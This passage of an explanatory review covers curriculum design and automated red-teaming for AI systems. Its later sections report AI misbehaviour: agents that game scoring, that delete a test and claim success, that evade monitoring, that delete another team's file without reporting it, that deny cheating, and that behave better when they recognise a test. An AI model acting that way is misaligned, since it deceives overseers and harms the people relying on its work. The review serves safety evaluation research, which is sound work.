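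Copying may have done less harm than these rates suggest. Over most of training, the version that copied was on average three targets ahead of the version with the difficulty reward. A version rewarded only for new wording was eight behind, and one rewarded for both was 14 ahead. Each version ran only once, so differences this small are weak evidence of which reward is better. The evidence of copying is much clearer, and it suggests that designers should hide the reference from the proposer where they can. A penalty for similar wording could miss a theorem that states the same fact in different words.

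### What the remedies take away from the learner

The most drastic remedy is to stop training the proposer, so that it can't learn to exploit the reward. In Absolute Zero's fairly short runs, leaving the proposer untrained reduced the gain by only a fifth. But in the much longer Lean runs, the solver gradually mastered everything a frozen proposer could produce and ran short of useful exercises. This version did even worse than the one whose proposer had drifted into endless "or" clauses. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* also found that a solver with a frozen proposer quickly stopped improving.

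A gate restricts the proposer much less. The proposer still chooses the subject, difficulty and form of each exercise, but no longer decides what counts as valid. This control usually takes the least work, since a program can apply it to millions of exercises, but it does little to stop exercises that are valid but useless. Designers can extend the gate to catch some of these. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), for example, limits how many stored problems may share the same family, size and type of goal. A proposer could get around such a limit by changing the number of variables while keeping the underlying idea the same.

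Fixed answers and outside tests prevent the solver from controlling its own marks. They address a different problem from the gate, and a system that marks itself by agreement probably needs both the gate and these checks. A small set of problems with known answers is especially useful because it reveals a collapse without requiring anyone to label the training exercises. The leak experiment shows that these problems have to test the skill being trained, since a broad average can hide the loss of that skill.

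Using human-chosen targets and hidden reference problems lets the proposer invent exercises but not decide their purpose. This seems the most promising restriction for long training, because a useless exercise can have the same solve rate as a useful one. But it also narrows what the system will learn, since the proposer may get no reward for teaching a skill missing from the 32 reference problems, even if that skill would be valuable elsewhere.

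Outside material can also widen the range of exercises. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had models write 1,000 requests under various conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the most varied set had the equivalent of 12 kinds. When the prompts drew on a whole collection of 175 example instructions, the figure rose to 29. Expanding on a few examples at a time produced less variety, so how designers use outside material matters as well as how much they use. These figures measure only variety, and varied exercises could still teach very little.

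Liu and colleagues would go further and let the system search for outside material whenever it stops learning from its own exercises. This could relieve the shortage that stalled the solver when the gate was perfect. It would also let the proposer choose its own sources, and it could favour those that make its exercises look useful.

The same concern applies to a judge that learns during training. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed judge to become inadequate as the problems get harder, and suggest training it to recognise exercises that soon lead to a solved target. The judge would then learn from Lean-checked proofs of problems the proposer did not choose. If it learned instead from the solver's success on the proposer's own exercises, it could learn to treat the "or" clauses as good teaching.

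## Choosing training environments by how far the agent falls short

The coin toss and the half-learned calculation have the same solve rate but differ in regret, the gap between the best score achievable in an environment and the agent's score there. The coin toss has a regret of zero, because no solver can do better, and the calculation has a regret of one half. Choosing environments by regret should therefore avoid those that are merely unpredictable. But regret is difficult to calculate because the best achievable score is usually unknown.

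### Three mazes and two agents

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed estimating regret with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. A designer network builds a maze by placing the starting point, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt the maze several times. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist provides an estimate of what is possible. The designer's reward is

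estimated regret = antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score

The antagonist receives the same reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

Suppose an agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, with a deduction for slow routes, and nothing for failing. The table uses made-up scores to compare PAIRED's designer with a purely adversarial one, whose reward is the negative of the protagonist's score.

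| Maze | Protagonist's average | Antagonist's best | Adversarial designer's reward | PAIRED designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Winding but solvable | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The adversarial designer gets the most reward by walling off the goal, which teaches the protagonist nothing. PAIRED's designer gets no reward for that maze, because the antagonist fails too, or for the open room, because both agents succeed. It is rewarded only for the winding maze, which the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Among such mazes, the easiest gives the most reward, because the antagonist loses fewer points for time. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the reward disappears and the designer has to build a harder one.

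Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes drawn by people. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a harder one in 18 percent. Agents trained against an adversarial designer solved Labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and never solved the harder maze, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs. In a second test, the designer pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the researchers lifted the limits on the designer's strength, the adversarial designer drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's designer kept the task feasible.

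The regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill, so the designer gets no reward for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve yet. Comparing the antagonist's best score with an average can also reward the designer for the coin toss. An antagonist with four guesses has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one right, so the estimated regret averages about 0.44 when the true regret is zero. This kind of luck matters less in mazes whose walls don't move.

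### What the guarantee covers

Dennis and colleagues treat the designer and the antagonist as one side and the protagonist as the other. They prove that if training settles at a point where neither side can do better, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy, meaning that its largest regret in any environment is as small as any policy could make it. The proof assumes that the designer and the antagonist jointly find their best response to the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several networks against one another may never reach such a point. The guarantee also covers only environments that the designer can build.

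The policy with the smallest maximum regret is not always the one with the highest minimum score. Suppose policy A scores 0 in both of two environments, and policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. A has the higher minimum score, but its maximum regret is 100, while B's is 1. Dennis and colleagues also prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of scores within either group.

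Even a policy that meets the guarantee may still have much to learn. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that cannot tell them apart will have some regret however well it plays. If that regret is 0.5 and the agent has an avoidable regret of 0.3 in other mazes, the designer keeps choosing the ambiguous pair. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes this stagnation and proposes addressing it with a stricter goal, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret.

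### What the practical scores measure

Later methods such as Prioritised Level Replay drop the antagonist. They generate random environments, give each a score meant to approximate regret, and train repeatedly on the highest-scoring ones. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to environments it has already chosen. One common score is the highest reward the agent has earned in an environment minus the reward it predicts for itself. Another is the average amount by which results exceed the agent's predictions.

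In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked what these scores measure for a simulated robot that navigates using distance sensors. They collected 2,500 environments, spread evenly from ones the robot never solved to ones it always solved. The score based on the highest past reward rose slightly with the success rate but did not correlate with whether the robot was at an intermediate stage of learning. The other score correlated weakly with this, but was so noisy that it also favoured environments the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that a robot with such a limited view predicts its own rewards badly, which distorts both scores.

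Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, scores each environment by *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate in it. It periodically tries the agent on thousands of random environments, stores those with the highest scores, and draws about half of the training environments from that store and the rest at random.

To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable environments and found the ones where each trained agent did worst. They then tested each agent again on its worst environments, because an environment can land in that group through bad luck, and the first scores would make the agent look weaker than it is. On the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success rates, but Sampling for Learnability did better in the worst cases. It also did better in the worst cases than the regret-based methods tested on two sets of grid puzzles,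 and it beat them throughout training on a task with several robots.

These results are evidence against the estimates of regret more than against regret itself. On the single-robot task, a version that used almost exact regret, calculated only on environments known to be solvable, performed as well as Sampling for Learnability. When the researchers included unsolvable environments, the same calculation did badly because it treated every failure as room for improvement. The solve-rate formula avoids unsolvable environments without anyone having to identify them. However, Rutherford and colleagues limit it to deterministic, pass-or-fail tasks, which excludes the coin toss that would otherwise get the highest score.

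A more recent proposal takes into account how practice on one task affects the others. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that picking the task with the greatest expected improvement is optimal if all tasks matter equally, practice on one does not affect the rest, and practice does not change what the agent can learn later. Gathering wood in a survival game breaks the last two conditions, because an agent that can gather wood can then learn to make tools.

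One method has a language model estimate, before training, which tasks would help with which others and when each task is likely to be within the agent's reach. It combines these estimates with the agent's measured progress. In tests on 256 goals in the game Craftax, this combination helped most when the aim was to learn one particular goal. It helped even with some goals on which progress measurements alone achieved little or nothing. Gains across the whole set were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse behaviours it had learned. The language model makes its estimates only once and considers only how tasks help each other, so the method cannot anticipate that practising one task might make the agent worse at another.

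### Finding the mazes that reveal a wrong goal

A mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead, and few training mazes would reveal the mistake. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether choosing environments by regret would find the rare mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

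The theory starts from the fact that training rarely finds the best possible policy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, training stops within 0.02 of the best average score, and 1 percent of the mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner plays the other 99 percent perfectly and loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop with this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95 percent of the mazes used later, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of those, its average loss there exceeds 0.76.

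A regret-maximising designer can present the revealing mazes every time, which raises this mouse's regret above 0.8. An agent that sees the whole maze could in principle play every maze perfectly, so its largest regret can be as low as zero. An agent trained to within 0.02 of that minimum therefore loses at most 0.02 on average, whatever mix of these mazes it meets later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy whose average loss stays this small on every possible mix must have a largest regret close to the minimum.

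The proof assumes that the designer can produce the revealing mazes and that the reward is correct in them. If the reward were wrong in those rare mazes, the designer would find them just as easily, and training would teach the agent the wrong goal more thoroughly. For agents that see only part of a maze, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much regret is unavoidable.

The experiments used three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid:

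- In the corner task, the cheese is normally in the top-left corner.
- In the dish task, the cheese normally lies on a dish. The agent's input encodes the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which makes the dish a tempting goal.
- In the chest task, the agent earns a point for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes normally have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The revealing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests.

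Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. With ordinary training on random mazes, agents learned the intended goal only when that share reached about 10 percent in the corner and chest tasks and 1 percent in the dish task. Below these levels, they still did well on normal mazes but went for the corner, the dish or surplus keys in the revealing ones, so they were competent but had learned the wrong goal.

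In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1 percent of the mazes were revealing, and some worked with fewer. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing mazes tested. In the dish task, even 1,500 million steps of training on random mazes gave less protection than most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

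But computing exact regret required an algorithm that solved every maze, which for the chest task meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. When ACCEL instead estimated regret in that task from the agent's own best past score, it did worse than random training. Suppose a maze has three chests within reach, but the agent has never opened more than one and usually opens one. The estimated regret is close to zero, so the method discards the maze that would expose the agent's fixation on keys. *No Regrets* had criticized a similar score, and here the flaw defeats the method's safety purpose.

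A regret-based method also cannot select a maze that is never generated. When none of the training mazes were revealing, ACCEL succeeded only in a version whose random changes could move the cheese or alter the numbers of keys and chests. The researchers had to let the cheese move, though they did not need to know which wrong goal the agent would learn. Even some fairly robust agents failed to collect the cheese in particular squares.

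The experiments also confirmed the problem with a purely adversarial designer. In the corner task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose mazes for low scores instead of high regret. In most runs, about 80 percent of the stored mazes were then unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary random mazes. The resulting agents did badly even on normal mazes.

### Language models that write environments

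A designer that places walls on a grid can vary only what the grid allows, but a language model can write a whole environment as a program, including its rules, hidden state and scoring. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to write such environments and to act in them. Some are reasoning games, and others are simulated sets of tools with a database and several user requests. Most other systems that generate environments for language-model agents keep the generator fixed.

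SPADE estimates regret without a second agent. For each environment, the model writes a hint that may explain the key idea but must not give the exact answer. It then attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, and the difference in average score is the estimated regret. In one audio-tuning game, the model averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without, a regret of 0.35. Regret should be low for impossible and easy environments, because the hint should barely change the score.

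This regret makes up only 40 percent of the designer role's reward. The other 60 percent depends on the solve rate without the hint and is highest when that rate is between 40 and 60 percent. Because the model writes both the task and the hint, it can inflate the gap by leaving something essential out of the task and putting it in the hint. The solve-rate component limits this, since the model must still succeed about half the time without the hint to earn the full reward for that component. During training, the share of physics environments whose opening message included the governing formula fell from 25 to 5 percent. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the environments becoming harder, but moving information into the hint could produce the same pattern.

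The 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning and coding benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3 when it trained on its own games, compared with 53.0 for the best alternative using a fixed set of environments. Training on self-written tool environments raised the score on one test of multi-step tool use from 62.0 to 75.9. Outside material mattered here too. When the designer role no longer received documents from a large text collection, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and the benchmark average reached only 53.5.

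It is unclear how much of the gain came from regret. Replacing the whole reward with a measure of how far performance departed from its recent average still gave 55.9, and the main comparisons did not include a version that used only the solve-rate component. In the two smaller models, estimated regret was negative for long stretches, meaning that hints made performance worse, yet their averages still rose by more than 5 points.

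The larger safety question is who checks the scoring code. In Absolute Zero, the model wrote the exercises but Python determined the right answers, whereas in SPADE the model also writes the program that awards the score. Automatic checks reject programs that contain syntax errors or fail to run. For tool environments, a further test resets the program under several random seeds and runs every success criterion, and a language model checks that some tool can satisfy each criterion. These checks test whether the scoring works, but not whether it rewards the right thing.

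Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel an order and refund the payment, but the scoring code tests only for the cancellation. The program could still pass all these checks, because it runs, resets properly and has a tool that cancels orders. An agent that cancelled the order but skipped the refund would get full marks, and training would reinforce that behaviour. The designer role's reward does not penalise the error, because a flawed environment can still have a middling solve rate and a useful hint. The benchmark gains suggest that such errors did not outweigh the benefits of training, but they don't show how common the errors were. People could estimate that by reading a random sample of the programs alongside the attempts that earned full marks.

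## Automated red-teaming: AI systems that search for failures

A designer trained on regret looks for mazes where an agent does badly, so that the agent can practise in them. Red-teamers use a similar search to check whether a finished system is safe to use. Random tests are seldom enough, because the worst failures may be too rare to show up in them.

Suppose a team wants to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If it fails exactly that often, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* random tests is

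(1 − 0.00001)^*n*

This falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 300,000, so the team needs 300,000 random tests without a failure. For any small failure rate, the number of tests required is about three divided by the rate. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the same rule, the carmaker would have to drive about 300 million test miles without an accident.

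### Predicting where an agent will fail

Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. A typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs. Testing it on 300,000 random runs, more than its training had used, would still have had a 6.5 percent chance of producing no falls.

To direct the search, the researchers trained a network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from a given starting situation. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from runs made during training by earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. The tester then draws many starting situations at random, runs the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. This saves time because a prediction takes almost no time compared with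 a run.

| Task | Random tests needed to find a failure | Directed tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians for five agents on each task. The typical reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random tests and 6 minutes with directed ones, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The search still works if every predicted risk is ten times too high, because the situations stay in the same order. But the order will be wrong if the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions did not. A simpler method, which reruns every situation where the agent failed during training, has a similar weakness. It was often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those situations but still failed in others.

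Directed tests also helped with choosing between agents. After 500,000 random tests, 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid had never fallen, so those tests could not rank the 36. The version chosen using directed testing was more than three times as reliable as the expected choice using random testing.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of search for failures in chatbots. One language model writes questions, the chatbot answers them, and a trained classifier flags offensive replies.

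Perez and colleagues first had the attacking model continue a list of questions to ask someone. It generated half a million questions, and 3.7 percent of them drew offensive replies, which gave 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test by hand. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more offensive a classifier rated the reply. The share of questions that drew offensive replies rose above 40 percent, but the attacker was mostly repeating one successful pattern, and 78 percent of its questions contained the same word.

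Training rewards the thousandth success of one kind as much as the first success of another, so the attacker learns to repeat what works most often. Suppose a chatbot has ten weaknesses. Questions aimed at one of them succeed 40 percent of the time, and questions aimed at any of the others succeed 5 percent of the time. An attacker that spreads its questions evenly succeeds 8.5 percent of the time and will eventually find all ten, while one that concentrates on the easiest succeeds 40 percent of the time but finds only one. If developers fix that one, the attacks will stop working even though the other nine weaknesses remain.

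The same drift can happen within a conversation. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), attacking models tended to move from topics on which they rarely succeeded to easier ones.

Perez and colleagues limited the repetition by penalising the attacker for straying far from how it wrote before reinforcement learning. With a strong enough penalty, its questions were about as varied, and as likely to succeed, as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot. The people and the models still probed different things. About 36 percent of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of the trained attackers'. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend using automated search to supplement human testing.

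A trained attacker can also earn its reward by finding the classifier's mistakes. In an example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which adds a reward for novelty, a chatbot was asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend. It politely replied that cats cannot be friends with people, and the classifier gave this reply a 98.7 percent probability of being toxic. No human participant in the study got a reply that scored above 50 percent. The paper presents this difference as a strength of automated search, but part of the advantage may have come from replies that the classifier misjudged.

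Even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. A million random replies would then include 100 real failures and about 1,000 false alarms. An attacker rewarded for flags could increase the share of false alarms by learning what triggers them. Perez and colleagues advise using an unreliable classifier only to find candidates, which people or other classifiers then check.

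### How Bloom and Petri work

In current systems, language models write scenarios, act them out and grade the results. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool that measures how often a model shows a behaviour chosen by researchers. One such behaviour is delusional sycophancy, in which a chatbot goes along with a user's delusions. Bloom works in four stages:

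1. A model reads the researchers' description of the behaviour, along with any example conversations, and writes a fuller account of what to look for.
2. It invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, such as a user who believes in a telepathic link with a pet. It specifies the situation, the user and the instructions that the tested model will receive.
3. A model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the tested model calls. It adapts to each reply, and stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
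4. A judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. Another judge then writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, running three sets of 100 conversations for each model on each behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 was both the tester and the judge at every stage.

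Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released two months before Bloom, explores more broadly than Bloom does. People write short seed instructions that describe scenarios to try. An auditor model acts out each scenario with the tested model, and a judge model scores the transcript for many kinds of misbehaviour at once. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else, which Bloom's simulated user cannot do. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first trial covered 14 models. Researchers might use Petri to discover a problem and then Bloom to measure how common it is.

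Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The handover coincided with version 3.0.

### Checking the grades against people's

Gupta and colleagues graded 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. A rank correlation is 1 when two graders put the conversations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.1 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93.

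A high rank correlation does not guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. A judge that scored every conversation two points lower than people did would have a perfect rank correlation but put many conversations below the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues also compared agreement at low, medium and high scores. People and Opus 4.1 agreed most often at the two extremes, and their few large disagreements had no common cause. But the Claude judges had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

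In another check, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering users or defending the moral worth of objects, and hid these instructions from the simulated user and the judge. Bloom clearly distinguished the altered models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often as the altered one. The experiment is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour once researchers have described it, but it does not test whether an automated search would find a problem that nobody had thought to describe.

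### When tester, judge and tested model share a family

A judge might be lenient towards models from its own family, or miss faults it shares with them. Leniency is a realistic concern because models sometimes favour options they are told are their own. Gupta and colleagues measured this bias by asking models to make choices such as picking the best of several similar research abstracts, one of which the model was told it had written. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it reasoned for longer, mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

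That experiment tested a different task, so it does not show whether Claude judges grade Claude conversations leniently. The comparison with human grades does not settle the question either, because a correlation across 40 conversations from various models could remain high even if the judge were slightly lenient towards one model family.

The evidence that the choice of tester matters is clearer. Gupta and colleagues used four models as testers, each acting out the same scenarios with some of the altered models. One altered model became steadily more cheerful and energetic over a conversation. When GPT-5 tested it, its average score was only about one point higher than the ordinary model's, but with the other testers the gap was about six points. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best tester overall, but all the tested models were also versions of Claude, so it may not be better at testing other models.

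The model that writes the scenarios also affects the test. When the researchers asked for questions on politics, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduces the influence of any one model family by using several. A Claude model and a GPT model each act out 181 seed instructions, producing 362 transcripts for every tested model. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then score each transcript, giving 1,086 scores. If one judge rates its own family's misbehaviour 0.03 too low on the scale from 0 to 1, the average falls by only 0.01.

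The same design could measure favouritism directly. Suppose the Claude judge scores Claude models 0.05 lower than GPT models for deception, while the other two judges put the gap at 0.02 on the same transcripts. The extra 0.03 would suggest that the Claude judge is lenient towards its own family, or that the GPT judge is lenient towards its own, which would narrow the gap the other two judges report. Comparing each pair of judges would help to separate these explanations. These comparisons would not reveal a fault that all three judges miss, so people would still have to grade a sample.

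### From failures found to failures in use

A directed search finds more failures than ordinary use would produce, so its failure rate is not the rate that users will experience. Suppose a risky situation arises once in 1,000 uses, and the system fails in it 5 percent of the time and never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or 0.005 percent. A tester that draws the risky situation half the time will see failures in 2.5 percent of tests, 500 times the true rate.

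Testers can correct for this by importance sampling, which gives each test a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in real use / probability that the tester draws it

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed tests divided by the number of tests. Here the risky situation has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 tests, the tester draws it about 500 times and sees about 25 failures. Their total weight is 0.05, so the estimated rate is 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, which is the true rate. A random tester would need about 500,000 tests to see 25 failures.

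Uesato and colleagues prove that a tester gets the most precise estimate of a system's failure rate by drawing each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two situations are equally common but the system fails four times as often in one of them, the tester should draw that one twice as often.

Using this rule with their learned predictor, they needed 750 runs to estimate the car's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent reliability, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold savings are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover all the common ways of failing. The researchers confirmed the estimates with millions of random simulated runs, which would be impractical with a real car.

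### When the reweighting breaks down

The correction is right on average only if the tester has some chance of drawing every situation in which the system can fail. It cannot account for failures in situations the tester never tries, such as those involving a topic that an attacker has abandoned.

The estimate is also unreliable when the tester draws a situation too rarely. In the example, ordinary situations make up 99.9 percent of use but only half of the tests, so each has a weight of about 2. Suppose the system also fails in one ordinary use in 100,000, which raises the true rate to 0.006 percent. A set of 1,000 tests has a 99.5 percent chance of containing no such failure, in which case the estimate is about 0.005 percent, which is slightly too low. If the set contains one such failure, the estimate rises to about 0.2 percent, which is far too high.

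Grading mistakes can distort the estimate even more. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the 500 ordinary tests, those five false alarms have a total weight of about 10, which alone raises the estimated failure rate to 1 percent, 200 times the original true rate.

With conversations, the weights are hard to calculate. Nobody knows exactly how often real users say what Bloom's simulated user says, and small differences multiply with each message. If the simulated user is ten times as likely as a real one to send each of five messages, the whole conversation is 100,000 times as likely in the test. Overestimating each of those five ratios by a factor of two would change the final estimate by a factor of 32. Anthropic does not attempt this correction for Petri. It advises comparing models' scores instead of reading them as absolute rates, because those rates depend on a largely arbitrary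 mix of seed instructions.

Researchers can avoid the problem for fairly common failures by studying real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. About 2 percent contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of overstating success. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. The sessions came from a public dataset and one organisation's own work, so the rates may differ elsewhere. A sample this size would have only about an 8 percent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

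### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

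| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan tested 20 models, and the seven that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

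The large differences are probably real, but the small ones may not be. An average of 0.8 percent could mean that a model cheated in 20 percent of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, so replacing a single scenario could change the order of the top models. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, so a score of 4.1 percent does not mean that a model cheats on 4.1 percent of everyday jobs.

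The AI Security Institute's cheating rates come from cybersecurity tasks, so they are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models the institute tested would not admit to cheating when asked.

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from the argument that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Some experimental evidence supports this argument. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. However, that study is evidence about the effects of rewarding cheating, and a model's score on Gray Swan's benchmark does not show how the model came to cheat.

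Gray Swan also runs contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In November 2026, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models, and 11.4 percent succeeded against the least resistant. At a rate of 0.3 percent, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that rate is acceptable therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices.

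### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on tests that somebody built. A model that recognises those tests may behave better in them than in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise them from training data. But a model can still recognise an unfamiliar test if the scenario seems artificial.

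*Petri 2.0* separates the clues that a model is being tested into two kinds. Some are part of what the test measures, such as giving the model unusual authority or access to sensitive information. Others are avoidable, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obvious bait. To reduce the avoidable ones, Anthropic added a classifier that checks what the auditor is about to send and triggers a rewrite if it seems unrealistic. People also revised the seed instructions by adding specific names and places, removing remarks that implied nobody was watching, and moving opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation.

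With the revised instructions alone, the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 21.7 percent. It fell by 37.2 percent with the classifier alone and by 47.3 percent with both. With both, a model that had mentioned a test in 20 percent of transcripts would do so in about 10.5 percent. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced such unspoken recognition.

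Most models misbehaved about as often after these changes. This could mean that recognising the test had made little difference to their behaviour. But several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests that some had overlooked the better-hidden bait. If greater realism makes a model less guarded but also less likely to notice the bait, the two effects could cancel out. Testers would have to count separately how often a model noticed the bait and how often it then took it.

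Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an Anthropic audit that used interpretability tools to examine models' internal activity as well as their words. A judge found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already noted that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

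How misleading an audit is depends on which scenarios the model recognises as tests, as well as on the 43 percent figure. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of all transcripts, but never in the 43 percent where awareness of a test shapes its choices. Its rate in the remaining 57 percent is then about 1.8 percent, a modest correction. This correction assumes that the two groups of transcripts are equally tempting. If the model mostly recognises the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, the audit could miss nearly all of the misbehaviour.

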